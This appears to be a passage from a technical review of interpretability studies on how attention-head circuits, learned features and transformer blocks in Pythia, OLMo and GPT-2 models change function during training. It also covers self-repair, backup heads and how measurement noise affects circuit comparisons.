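- **Indirect object identification (IOI):** complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary" rather than "John".
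- **Greater-than:** complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32.
- **Subject-verb agreement:** continue "The keys on the cabinet" with "are" rather than "is".
- **Gendered pronouns:** continue "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" with "he".

Once a model had learned a task, its performance rarely declined. The main exception was the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, which got worse at verb agreement near the end of training. But components entered and left the circuits throughout training, although the circuits gradually came to resemble the final ones. Larger models had larger circuits, whose components tended to change less, but the gendered-pronoun circuit still changed considerably late in training.

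### Heads for the same task come and go

The clearest individual cases come from the Pythia model with 160 million parameters. In the IOI task, name-mover heads copy the right name. L4H6 began to behave like one after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion, so it did this for less than a tenth of the 300-billion-token run. Towards the end of training, L5H9, the main successor head, stopped promoting the next item in sequences such as days of the week. L11H0 began to promote it more strongly at the same time, which looks like relocation.

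To score a name-mover head, Tigges and colleagues calculate what the head would write if it attended only to a given name, and check whether that name is among the five tokens this output promotes most. The successor score checks whether a head's weights promote "Tuesday" more than any other candidate after "Monday". Both scores depend on very little of the network outside the head, so a drop is unlikely to be due only to other heads starting to compensate.

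But the scores don't measure where the head attends or what depends on its output. L4H6 is in the fifth of 12 layers, so it might have started passing names on in a form that only later layers can use. Its score would then fall even though it still helped with the task. Ablating L4H6 before and after the change would show whether it still helped, and ablating L5H9 and L11H0 would show whether one really took over from the other. Tigges and colleagues don't report these comparisons.

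In most models, the gains didn't fully make up for the losses, so the total successor score of the heads in the greater-than circuit eventually fell, even though performance on the task did not. Tigges and colleagues suggest that fewer heads may have been performing the task, each with a larger effect on the output.

### The steps of the task stay the same

To find out whether the models switched to a different method when their heads changed, Tigges and colleagues worked out how the finished 160-million-parameter model performs the IOI task, then tested for the same steps at earlier checkpoints:

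1. Induction heads detect that "John" has appeared before. In larger models, duplicate-token heads, which attend from a token to its earlier occurrence, also do this.
2. S-inhibition heads ("S" stands for subject) use this information to steer the name-mover heads away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads copy "Mary" to the end of the prompt, while copy suppression heads lower the scores of names that have already appeared and that earlier layers favour.

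Each step was tested with path patching, which replaces one head's output with its output on an altered prompt but lets the change reach only chosen later components. For example, researchers can change what an S-inhibition head sends to the name-mover heads while the other heads are held fixed. The resulting change in the model's output shows how much that connection matters.

The ratio for each step is the effect of the expected kind of head divided by the effect of all the heads that could influence the same target. If S-inhibition heads accounted for 6 units of a total effect of 10 on the name-mover heads, the ratio would be 60%. The ratios were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. They stayed roughly level in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, even as individual heads gained and lost functions.

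Because the researchers reclassified the heads at each checkpoint, a ratio could stay high when one name-mover head replaced another. This is good evidence that the last step survived changes in the heads that performed it. The evidence for the first step is weaker. A head counted as an induction or duplicate-token head if its score was above average, and many heads in any model will meet that standard. A ratio just above 50% also leaves almost half of the effect unexplained, so the model could have used another method alongside the known one.

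Tigges and colleagues tested the algorithm's stability only on IOI. They caution that harder tasks may allow more solutions, in which case a model might change its method as well as its heads.

### Induction heads also turn over

In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Yongzhong Xu looked for turnover among induction heads in three models. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are ordinary transformers. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many feed-forward blocks, so it uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters per token.

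Xu's test uses 2,000 sequences of random tokens in which a pair AB appears once and A later appears again. A head's selectivity is its attention from the second A to B, divided by a baseline for the other positions. Xu counts a head as part of the induction circuit if its selectivity is at least 50. Xu applies this test to every head at every checkpoint, whereas Yin and Steinhardt traced the final heads back through training.

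In each model, the induction circuit that first formed overlapped little with the final one. The IoU was 0.33 in Pythia and OLMo, and 0.29 in OLMoE. It stayed between 0.2 and 0.5 with selectivity cutoffs from 30 to 100. A separate calibration of the measure, covered later, is relevant to how many of these changes could be noise.

These similar IoU values come from different kinds of change. In Pythia and OLMoE, some early induction heads lost the pattern while others gained it. Of the two most selective early heads in OLMoE, L7H15 fell from 165 to 3 and L6H1 from 156 to 1, while L9H8 rose from 25 to 165. In OLMo, no head left the circuit. Its final circuit has only three heads, so an IoU of 0.33 means that it started with one and two joined later. If it had started with two, the IoU would have been 0.67, because one head makes a large difference in a circuit this small.

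In Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE, no head that became an attention sink stopped being one. A sink is a head that puts most of its attention on the first token whatever the content. The number of sinks grew from 7 to 63 in Pythia, from 11 to 202 in OLMo and from 4 to 176 in OLMoE. By contrast, 22 OLMoE heads stopped attending mainly to the current token and 29 others started, although the total rose only from 37 to 44.

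A head that is a sink on this test may still be useful on other inputs. It might attend to the first token when its usual input is missing and respond normally when that input appears. The test uses only random tokens, so it can't identify such heads.

### Some former induction heads still support copying

Xu tested whether former induction heads still mattered by setting their outputs to zero and measuring how often the model predicted B. The table shows the resulting change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the circuit first formed and at the end of training.

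| Heads removed | What they became | At formation | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia: three former induction heads | Sinks | −10.2 | +0.3 |
| Pythia: final induction circuit | Induction heads | – | −3.8 |
| OLMoE: all former induction heads | Sinks or duplicate-token heads | −10.3 | −4.0 |
| OLMoE: L6H1 | Duplicate-token head | – | −3.1 |
| OLMoE: L10H2 | Sink | – | −0.3 |
| OLMoE: heads that joined later | Induction heads | −1.7 | −4.3 |

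Removing the three Pythia heads hurt performance early in training but not at the end. Because the same group was measured both times, this is good evidence that the model stopped depending on those heads, at least for this task. OLMoE's former induction heads still mattered at the end, and Xu attributes the difference to what the heads became. Removing L6H1 alone, which had become a duplicate-token head, lowered performance by 3.1 points, while removing L10H2, which had become a sink, had almost no effect.

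L10H2 is weaker evidence of retirement than the Pythia heads because the paper gives no separate result for it early in training. Its selectivity peaked at only 59, compared with 156 for L6H1, so it may never have contributed much.

L6H1's selectivity for the induction pattern fell to 1 and it became strongly selective for the duplicate-token pattern, which suggests that the head was reassigned. However, the model still depended on L6H1 to continue repeated sequences, so the head had not clearly lost its earlier function. This may be because its attention shifted by only one position. In a sequence such as "A B … A", an induction head attends from the second A to B, whereas a duplicate-token head attends from the second A to the first, which can help other heads find B.

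Another OLMoE head, L3H15, supports this explanation. It was a duplicate-token head throughout training and never showed the induction pattern, yet removing it at the end of training lowered accuracy by 3.2 points, compared with an average of about 0.5 for random heads from the same layer. The induction score therefore misses some of the heads that copying depends on. Likewise, the heads whose induction scores fell in Yin and Steinhardt's study could still contribute more to copying than those scores suggest.

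Whether L6H1 changed function also depends on how narrowly one defines a function. The head seems to have kept the broad function of helping to continue repeated sequences. But if finding the earlier A and retrieving B count as separate functions, it may have switched from retrieving B to finding the earlier A. Showing this would require tracing which later heads use its output, for example with path patching.

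The ablation figures also suggest that the copying ability itself may not have been steady. Removing heads can't lower a model's accuracy by more than its starting value, so Pythia and OLMoE must each have scored above 10% when their circuits formed. Xu gives an accuracy of only 4–5% at the end of training, so accuracy on this test fell by at least half. The models didn't necessarily become worse at copying in ordinary text, though. Random tokens are unusual input, and a model that has learned more about real text may be less likely to predict that they will repeat.

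The paper is a single-author preprint. It samples at most ten checkpoints per model, and only eight for OLMoE, whose first checkpoint comes after 20 billion tokens. Each model comes from one training run, and OLMoE is the only model in which induction heads became duplicate-token heads. A change of 3 points is large relative to the final accuracy of 4–5%, but Xu notes that a single random control could also shift the result by several points. The comparisons therefore use four to eight sets of control heads.

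### Other heads can compensate at once

One explanation for steady performance is self-repair, in which later parts of the network partly compensate when a researcher removes a head. This happens within a single forward pass, without further training.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it with logits, the scores that a model turns into probabilities. A head's direct effect is the amount its output adds to the logit of the right token, ignoring anything it does through later layers. Self-repair is the difference between the actual change in the logit and the change in the direct effect:

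self-repair = Δlogit − Δ(direct effect)

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit of "Mary". If removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda replaced the outputs of individual heads in Pythia 1B with outputs from unrelated text, and also tested a range of other models. They found self-repair in many later heads, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. In some cases the logit of the correct token even rose.

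Layer normalisation partly compensates for the removal of a head. Removing a head often shortens the residual stream's vector, so the rescaling amplifies what remains. A rough estimate is that this offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect. Feed-forward neurons that normally cancel some of the head's output also contribute. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, removing the head can also remove the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3.

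Attention heads can cancel other heads' output in the same way. According to *Copy Suppression* (2023), two such heads account for 39% of the self-repair on the IOI task in the smallest GPT-2. Some of the rest comes from backup heads, which use a different mechanism.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how much these backup heads can compensate for lost heads. In the smallest GPT-2, removing the three main name-mover heads reduced the average lead of the right name over the wrong one from 2.57 to 2.29 logits. After the removal, the combined contribution of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers held the backup heads at their outputs from the intact model, the lead fell by a further 0.57.

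The backup heads' measured contribution almost tripled although their weights stayed the same. Researchers comparing checkpoints could therefore see a head's effect grow and infer that a function had relocated to it, when the head could already perform that function and its effect grew because an earlier head had weakened. The successor score of L11H0 is less prone to this problem because it comes mostly from the head's own weights.

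Ablating one head at a time can also miss a backup, because removing it matters little while the main heads are working. To find backups, Gong and colleagues compare two effects:

growth(u) = (effect of removing u after removing the main heads) − (effect of removing u from the intact model)

Ranking heads by growth placed a known backup above another head about 94% of the time, compared with about 60% for ranking by single-head ablation and 50% for chance. A head that looks idle in the intact model may therefore be able to support the task as soon as others fail. This is another reason not to assume that the deactivated heads in OLMo-7B could not help with fact recall.

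### Backups may be working all along

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that backup components respond to the main component all the time and partly oppose it, and that removing the main component ends this opposition. They dispute the idea that backups switch on only after a failure.

A single ablation can't distinguish these explanations, since it compares only two states. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the strength of a signal gradually, in a task where models judge statements true or false. They set the signal to its normal value (λ = 1), removed the information that distinguishes true from false (λ = 0), or reversed it (λ = −1). If a later component r switches on only after a failure, its contribution should stay flat and then jump. They found that it usually changed along a nearly straight line:

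E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

Here own_r is the contribution when λ is 0, and γ_r is how strongly r responds to the signal. A negative γ_r means r contributes more to the correct answer as the signal weakens. Removing GPT-2's name-mover heads can serve as a rough illustration of λ = 0. The backup heads contributed 0.57 at λ = 1 and 1.68 at λ = 0, so own_r would be 1.68 and γ_r would be −1.11. Any two points fit a line, so Ahmad and colleagues also tested intermediate values.

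The researchers tested neurons and other small units in four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Of the 81 units that the signal could reach, 68 responded reliably, 52 of them with a negative γ. The proportion may differ among other units, because the researchers chose ones whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood. On the IOI task in the smallest GPT-2, seven of the ten testable heads followed the line, all with a negative γ.

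The results make a sudden switch unlikely for most of these units, but they don't rule out other smooth responses. Rushing and Nanda also observed that GPT-2's backup heads sometimes move names in ordinary text when nothing has been removed. If backup heads are already active, a model could start to compensate as soon as a head begins to weaken during training.

### Smaller Pythia models repair more of the damage

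The amount of repair depends heavily on model size. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, tested finished Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters on the IOI task. They removed heads that retrieve the right name and divided the result into five quantities:

H = D − R − B − N

D is the direct contribution of the removed heads, and H is the loss that reaches the output. R is the repair that comes from copy suppression heads subtracting less, B is the net change in all other heads and feed-forward layers, and N is the effect of normalisation. The table gives results in logits for removals of similar size. A negative loss means the correct name's lead grew.

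| Model | Contribution removed (D) | Loss at the output (H) | Loss with backup heads held fixed | Loss with backup and copy suppression heads held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

The smallest model fully made up for the damage, mostly because its copy suppression heads subtracted less. The largest model had much less copy suppression to reduce, so more than two thirds of the loss reached the output. Its backup heads still helped, since holding them fixed increased the loss by 0.30. Gupta and colleagues suggest that changes in other heads may cancel much of this help in larger models, but they haven't tested the idea.

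In these models, copy suppression heads normally lower the score of the right name. Tigges and colleagues found that in Pythia they help by lowering the score of the wrong name. The results may not conflict, because the two studies used different tests to identify the heads and the earlier study examined the 160-million-parameter model most closely.

Gupta and colleagues also tracked copy suppression through the training of four Pythia models. It broadly rose and fell with how much more strongly intermediate layers favoured the right name than the final output did. They suggest that copy suppression develops to correct this excess, but they did not test this by changing the training. If copy suppression changes during training, the model's capacity for repair probably changes too, which would alter the measured effect of an ablation.

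### Does self-repair explain steady performance during training?

Self-repair could have kept performance steady when L4H6 lost its name-mover behaviour. Later heads would have compensated immediately, and further training could have made the change permanent. Smaller Pythia models have less stable circuits and, at least on the IOI task, repair more of the damage. If losing a head barely affects performance, training exerts less pressure to preserve that head's function. The link between self-repair and circuit stability is speculative, because Gupta and colleagues did not test the 160-million-parameter model and IoU values are noisier for small circuits anyway.

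Redundancy alone may sometimes keep a task working. If ten heads each contribute a tenth of the correct answer's lead over the alternatives, losing one removes only a tenth of that lead, even if the other nine don't change. Tigges and colleagues found that larger models use more heads of the same kind for a task, so they may depend less on any one head. Training can also restore performance without self-repair. If a head weakens and predictions get worse, the next updates will strengthen whatever reduces the error.

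The order could also be the reverse. L11H0 may have learned to continue sequences first, which would have left L5H9 with little to contribute and allowed its weights to drift. Tigges and colleagues found the two changes at about the same time, so their data can't show which came first. They mention self-repair as a plausible explanation but leave the question to future work.

The evidence for self-repair is weaker for induction heads. Rushing and Nanda observed informally that models don't seem to repair the loss of induction or previous-token heads. When Xu removed the early induction heads, the drops were about 10 points, so the rest of the network could not fully replace them at that stage. However, Gong and colleagues found a weak positive relation between growth and actual repair across several kinds of heads, including induction heads, so some compensation seems possible.

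All these measurements of self-repair come from finished models. One could look for L4H6's backups shortly before it lost its name-mover behaviour, then check whether the same heads took over afterwards. If they did, self-repair would be a good explanation. If the new name-mover heads had shown no sign of being backups, further training would be the more likely explanation.

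## Do neurons and learned features change function too?

Whether a part of the network changed function can depend on how large a part one examines. In OLMo-7B, the labels of the feed-forward layers hardly changed, but this could hide changes among the thousands of neurons in each layer. A neuron is one row of W₁ and the matching column of W₂, so it detects one pattern and adds one vector to the residual stream. Suppose one neuron helps with capitals and another with sports, and they gradually exchange all their weights during training. Both neurons would have changed function, but comparing the layer before and after the exchange would show no difference, because its output is the sum of what its neurons add.

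Neurons are also hard to interpret because many respond to a mixture of unrelated inputs, so researchers often study features instead. A feature is a direction in activation space (a pattern of values across many dimensions) that represents something about the text, such as that a token names a capital city. When the two neurons trade places, the "capital city" feature in the residual stream stays the same, although a different neuron now produces it.

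### How researchers find features and match them over time

A sparse autoencoder (SAE), the tool that Kissane and colleagues used to study GPT-2's heads, rewrites an activation x as a sum of a few features. It computes:

- f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)
- x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The vector f has one entry per feature, usually many more than x has. Column i of W_dec is the direction of feature i, and fᵢ is how active that feature is. Training minimises the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖² plus a penalty on the total activity, so the SAE learns to reconstruct x with few active features. For "Ottawa", it might use features for capital cities, Canada and proper names, and leave thousands of others at zero. Researchers work out what a feature represents by reading the passages that activate it most strongly.

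An SAE trained on another checkpoint gives a separate list of features, and feature 512 in one list has no particular connection to feature 512 in the other. A crosscoder avoids this problem by learning a single list for several checkpoints at once. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, define it as follows:

- f(x) = σ(Σₜ W_encᵗ aᵗ(x) + b_enc)
- âᵗ(x) = W_decᵗ f(x) + b_decᵗ

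Here aᵗ(x) is the activation at checkpoint t for token x, âᵗ(x) is its reconstruction, and σ sets weak values to zero. The crosscoder combines the activations from all checkpoints into one set of feature activities, then reconstructs each checkpoint's activation with that checkpoint's own direction vectors. The penalty depends on a feature's activity multiplied by the length of its direction vector, so training shrinks the vector almost to zero at any checkpoint the feature doesn't help to reconstruct. The vector's length therefore shows how strongly the feature is present at each checkpoint, and comparing its direction across checkpoints shows whether the feature has rotated.

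Other studies match features differently. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, trained an ordinary SAE for each checkpoint, starting from the previous checkpoint's SAE so that every feature kept its number. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, trained independent SAEs, then paired features from neighbouring checkpoints if their activity on the same 20,000 tokens had a correlation of at least 0.5.

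### Features rotate while representing the same thing

Ge and colleagues trained crosscoders on activations from the middle of Pythia models with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters, using 32 checkpoints. Some features existed in the random starting weights and later faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000. In the smaller model, most of these later features were present at more than 60% of the checkpoints. Only 21 of the 32 checkpoints (66%) come from step 1,000 or later, so many features must have lasted for nearly all of the remaining training.

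New features also kept forming after the heads that might use them had formed. In the larger model, features that mark repeated sequences appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000, whereas Yin and Steinhardt found induction heads at around step 1,000. The information involved in copying may therefore have kept changing long after the heads qualified as induction heads.

Most features persisted, but their directions changed. Around step 1,000, the directions turned by nearly 90 degrees. They then rotated more slowly, and the final directions still resembled those from soon after the turn. Xu and colleagues also found that features in Pythia-410M kept drifting after it was clear what they represented and stabilised only late in training.

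A feature's direction can rotate without its function changing, because later layers can adapt to the new direction so that the feature affects predictions in the same way as before. An experiment by Stecher and colleagues on 51 persistent features in Pythia-160M illustrates how closely the rest of the network adapts to these rotations. At step 1,000, the features were already active on much the same tokens as at the end of training, but their directions bore almost no relation to the final ones. Putting the early directions into the final model raised its loss by 0.96 nats (a unit of prediction error), about as much as removing the features altogether (0.90 nats).

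The final model evidently can't use the old directions, but the later layers were different at step 1,000 and may have used the old directions the way the final layers use the new ones. Stecher and colleagues conclude that "function" settles before direction, but by function they mean which tokens activate a feature, not what the feature causes. They also selected features whose activity was stable, so it is less surprising than it seems that this activity settled early.

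These persistent features were important to the model. Nearly all of the increase in loss from removing them came from 19 features, many of which respond to broken characters and fragments of text rather than anything like facts. Removing the other 32, which have reasonably clear meanings, had almost no effect.

Stecher and colleagues also suggest that persistent features help later ones to form, which would be a kind of reuse. By the end of training, 64% of the active features in Pythia-160M were linked to a persistent feature, either directly or through other features. These links were based on overlap in the tokens that activate the features. Overlap is weak evidence of reuse, because a feature for words that begin sentences will overlap with one for "However" even if neither helped the other to form. The researchers acknowledge that their evidence is correlational.

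### A feature's effect on a task can change

Evidence of a change in function has to concern a feature's effect on the output. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, estimated such effects in Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM models with about a billion parameters. They trained crosscoders on two or three checkpoints at a time and tested subject-verb agreement. For each feature, they used gradients to estimate the indirect effect (IE), which is how much setting the feature to zero would weaken the model's preference for the right verb form. They then calculated each checkpoint's share of the total effect:

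RelIEᵢ(t) = |IEᵢ(t)| / Σₛ |IEᵢ(s)|

The table shows four features of the Pythia model after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens.

| What activates the feature | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "-ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| "man", alone or within a word | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

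The preposition feature may have formed late. The "man" feature is more surprising, because it affected agreement early, had almost no effect at 4 billion tokens, and then affected it again.

This is better evidence of functional change than a rotation is, but RelIE gives only shares, so it doesn't show how large an effect is. It also uses absolute values, so a feature with an effect of 0.2 at one checkpoint and −0.2 at another gets equal shares, although it first helped the model choose the right verb and later hindered it. And RelIE covers only one task, so a feature whose share falls may still be important for something else.

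Bayazit and colleagues report that features for particular tokens became less important as features for grammatical categories became more important. In the multilingual model BLOOM, many early features responded to only one language, while later ones were more often shared between languages. They say the early features merged into the later ones. But these changes in the population of features, like the growing number of specialised heads in OLMo-7B, don't show that one feature turned into another.

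Different features also contributed to the same task at different points in training. Ge and colleagues tracked the features that help Pythia-160M continue "The teachers near the desk" with "are". Features for plural nouns appeared first, followed by features for the phrase between the subject and the verb. Three of the features were each the largest contributor at different times. Removing a few dozen of the most important features disrupted performance on the task at checkpoints throughout training, which supports the estimates of their importance.

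None of these feature studies tested fact recall or tracked individual neurons, so they can't show whether neurons in OLMo-7B's apparently stable feed-forward layers switched from one kind of fact to another.

### How matching can create continuity or change

Each matching method assumes something about what makes two features the same. A crosscoder computes a single activation for each feature on each token and uses it for all checkpoints. It can therefore show a feature strengthening, weakening or rotating, but not a feature coming to represent something else. If a feature for all countries narrowed to European countries, the crosscoder would probably show one feature fading while another appeared, so the narrowing would look like replacement.

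Ge and colleagues found a real case of this. Three features in their largest crosscoder for Pythia-160M all responded to long passages with repeated text, but each existed during a different stretch of training. They then searched for similar features in crosscoders with between 6,144 and 98,304 features. After step 2,000, almost exactly one such feature was active at each checkpoint, but larger crosscoders divided the same period among more features. The number of apparent replacements therefore depended partly on the crosscoder size the researchers chose. They suggest that the activity patterns also changed slightly over training, so the splits may reflect real refinements.

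A crosscoder can also make a feature look more continuous than it was. Because it combines the activations from all checkpoints, it can use information from a late checkpoint to make the feature active on the right tokens, even if the early model couldn't distinguish them. The length of the feature's vector at the early checkpoint should show whether this has happened. To test this, Ge and colleagues trained classifiers to predict a feature's activity from one checkpoint's activations alone. The classifiers made larger errors where the vector was shorter, with an average correlation of −0.87, so length seems to be a good guide to whether a checkpoint really has the feature.

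The method of Xu and colleagues has the opposite weakness, because it can record one feature changing its meaning when the model has lost that feature and gained another. Each feature keeps its number, so they could track what it represents. In a sample of 256 features from Pythia-410M, some kept responding to the same token, some began as noise and came to represent something recognisable, and some shifted from one meaning to another. These shifts look like reassignment, but the numbers belong to the SAE rather than to the language model. If a feature disappears from the model, further training of the SAE can assign its number to an unrelated new feature. Xu and colleagues report a control experiment showing that their method didn't cause features to converge, but this doesn't rule out reused numbers in individual shifts.

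When a separate SAE is trained on each checkpoint, the main risk is mistaking a difference between SAEs for a change in the model. Two SAEs can divide similar activations into different features, so a feature may have no match at the next checkpoint even if the model still has it. In Pythia-160M, Stecher and colleagues could follow 43% of the most broadly active quarter of features from step 1,000 to the end of training, but only 0.6% of the least broadly active quarter. Ge and colleagues found much greater persistence in the same model. The two studies examined different layers and defined survival differently, but the contrast shows that a feature's measured lifetime can depend heavily on the method.

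The SAE can also fail. In the last layer of Pythia-160M, the number of active features fell from 612 to 39 between steps 80,000 and 120,000, while the model's predictions kept improving. By the end of training, replacing the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction harmed the model more than replacing them with their average. The activations had become concentrated in far fewer dimensions, and the SAE could no longer reconstruct them well. The drop in active features therefore isn't evidence that the model lost that many functions.

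### Predictions can depend on a small part of an activation

A representation can change considerably without affecting the output if the changes are in parts that later layers hardly use. Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, measured how much of an activation a model needs. They studied eight checkpoints of seven models, including three Pythia models and OLMo-1B. Instead of SAEs, they used four standard mathematical methods to break activations into coordinates. They then learned a mask z, which gives each coordinate a weight between 0 (removed) and 1 (kept), by minimising:

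F(z) = L(z) + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

The second term favours masks that keep less. In one version, L is the error in reconstructing the activation. In another, it is the change in the model's predictions when the masked activation replaces the original. The table gives typical results on new text.

| What the mask preserves | Share kept | Reconstruction error, as a share of total variation | Accuracy lost (percentage points) |
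|---|---|---|---|
| The activation | 73.0% | 21.5% | 0.37 |
| The predictions | 6.6% | 95.9% | 0.80 |

Masks chosen to preserve predictions reproduced almost none of the variation in the activations, but the model lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. Much of the variation therefore has little effect on the predictions tested, which is another reason not to infer a change in function from a change in activations alone.

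However, 6.6% is not the minimum that a model needs. Bernas and colleagues used the same λ for both versions even though the two kinds of loss have different scales, so the penalty may have removed more in one case than the other. They also tested only one predicted token per passage.

Despite its title, the paper doesn't identify when any concept becomes sufficient. Bernas and colleagues fitted new masks at every checkpoint and did not match the coordinates between checkpoints, so two masks of the same size could keep entirely different information.

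### Blocks keep their ranking while their effects change

In *Persistent Depth Ordering Amid Shifting Block-Bypass Responses in Language Model Pretraining*, Tao, Cheng and Xie (2026) studied larger components, whole blocks that each consist of one layer's attention heads and feed-forward layer. They bypassed one block at a time by passing its input on unchanged, then counted how often the model's most probable next token changed. They did this at five checkpoints of five models from the OLMo 2, SmolLM2 and Pythia families, starting about a tenth of the way through training. They tested some of the models on mathematical text and code as well as general text.

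The order of the blocks, from least to most sensitive, was fairly stable. The median rank correlation was 0.91 between neighbouring checkpoints and 0.68 between the first and last, where 1 means an identical order. The size of the effects changed more unevenly, with about a fifth of the blocks typically accounting for 65% of the total change. Neither result shows what the blocks do. A block could keep its rank while its heads and neurons took on different functions.

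Comparing kinds of text is more informative about specialisation. If a block moved from general processing to mathematics, bypassing it should increasingly affect mathematical text in particular. But in the three models that Tao and colleagues tested on all three kinds of text, the blocks whose bypassing effects changed most on one kind also tended to have the largest changes on the others, with a median correlation of 0.95. This gives no sign that blocks specialised in one of these broad kinds of text, although it doesn't rule out specialisation in narrower tasks or among the units inside a block.

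In six training runs of Pythia-160M, Tao and colleagues found that bypassing a block changed the top prediction 29% of the time at step 14,000 and 37% of the time at the end of training. Over the same period, the average block's contribution grew from 0.39 to 0.59 times the size of the residual stream. To separate the effect of this growth from that of changes in later layers, they rescaled the disturbance caused by a bypass to the same relative size at both checkpoints. Averaged over four sizes, the rescaled disturbance affected the output slightly less at the end of training, although at the smallest size it had slightly more effect.

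The blocks in these models therefore seem to have become more important mainly because they added more to the stream, not because later layers became more sensitive to them. The effect of ablating a component can grow in this way even if the component keeps doing the same thing. In OLMo 2 7B, by contrast, the relative size of the blocks' contributions hardly changed, and bypassing a block had less effect by the end of training.

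## How much role switching would noise alone produce?

Two checkpoints would give somewhat different results even if every component kept its function. We can't judge an IoU of 0.2 or a count of several hundred switches without knowing how much change noise alone would produce. Hakimi and colleagues didn't measure this for OLMo-7B, but we can estimate it roughly from their published figures.

Noise can enter a comparison at several points. The weights fluctuate between checkpoints. The circuits researchers find also depend on their choice of prompts and method. A threshold then turns each component's continuous score into a label, so a tiny difference in the score can change the label.

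In the OLMo-7B study, a label could change only if the model's weights changed. The study used the same sentences throughout, and its method, information flow routes, involves no random sampling, so it should give the same circuits every time on the same checkpoint and sentences. But the prompts, the method and the thresholds determine how small a weight change is enough to change a label.

### Small fluctuations in the weights

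Each training step adjusts the weights to fit one batch of text, and the next step adjusts them in a slightly different direction. While the learning rate is high, the weights keep moving even after the model has stopped improving at a task. All 40 intermediate checkpoints of OLMo-7B come from a period when the learning rate was high. A head's importance for "Ottawa" could therefore be just above the cutoff at one checkpoint and just below it at the next, with no long-term trend, and the head's label would change even though its function stayed the same.

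A head's selectivity score can vary while the head keeps its pattern. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* reports scores of 172, 151, 148 and 182 for L4H4, the strongest induction head in Pythia 1B, at four checkpoints between 6 billion and 300 billion tokens. The cutoff for the induction circuit is 50, so L4H4 keeps its label throughout. A head that averaged 50 and varied by the same proportion would keep joining and leaving the circuit, and the paper mentions some heads with scores near the cutoff. But a fall from 165 to 3, like that of L7H15 in OLMoE, is far too large to be this kind of fluctuation.

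The saved checkpoints of OLMo-7B would allow a direct measurement. Hakimi and colleagues note that the checkpoints are 500 steps (about 2 billion tokens) apart for the first 675 billion tokens, and the study used one in ten. If labels differed almost as much over 500 steps as over 5,000, most of the switches would be short-term fluctuations. If labels hardly differed over 500 steps, most of the switches would come from slower changes.

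### Other prompts and settings give other circuits

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample of prompts and measure how much it varies when the model doesn't change. They first measure how much the effect of patching a single connection varies between prompts, using the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the absolute value of the mean). In the smallest GPT-2, it was about 0.5 for exact patching and often above 1 for a fast gradient-based approximation.

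Averaging over enough prompts can still give a reliable estimate despite this variation. If the coefficient of variation is 1, the average over 100 independent prompts has a typical error of only 10%. But when a cutoff on these averages is used to choose which connections belong to the circuit, even a small error can move a connection near the cutoff in or out.

To see how much this matters, Méloux and colleagues made 100 new datasets by sampling the original prompts with replacement, then searched for a circuit using each. They used EAP-IG, a more refined method that averages gradients over several points between the original and altered inputs. Across three models and three tasks, pairs of circuits from the same model had an average IoU of only 0.56. Circuits were less stable in the 1-billion-parameter Llama models than in the smallest GPT-2.

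Newly generated prompts gave a higher average IoU, 0.79, and paraphrases gave 0.80. This is odd, since one would expect new prompts to change a circuit at least as much as resampling the old ones. The averages also cover slightly different tasks, because the paraphrase test didn't include subject-verb agreement. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average IoU under resampling is above 0.8, which their own circuits did not reach on average.

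Changing the settings of the search had larger effects. For the greater-than task in a Llama model, one configuration kept 10 connections and another kept 28, with three in common, giving an IoU of 0.086. The difference in size accounts for part of the low score, since the IoU would have been only 0.36 even if all 10 had been among the 28. On the IOI task, two configurations found the same six connections, while another found nine, including only one of those six.

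These IOI results are limited evidence about good circuits. The circuits had only 3 to 12 connections and disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of the prompts, so they explained little of its behaviour. Tigges and colleagues studied the same three tasks in the Pythia models but required circuits to keep at least 80% of the model's performance, so their circuits may be more stable. Even so, an IoU of 0.6 between two checkpoints is weak evidence of turnover if circuits found with different prompts at a single checkpoint could have a similar IoU.

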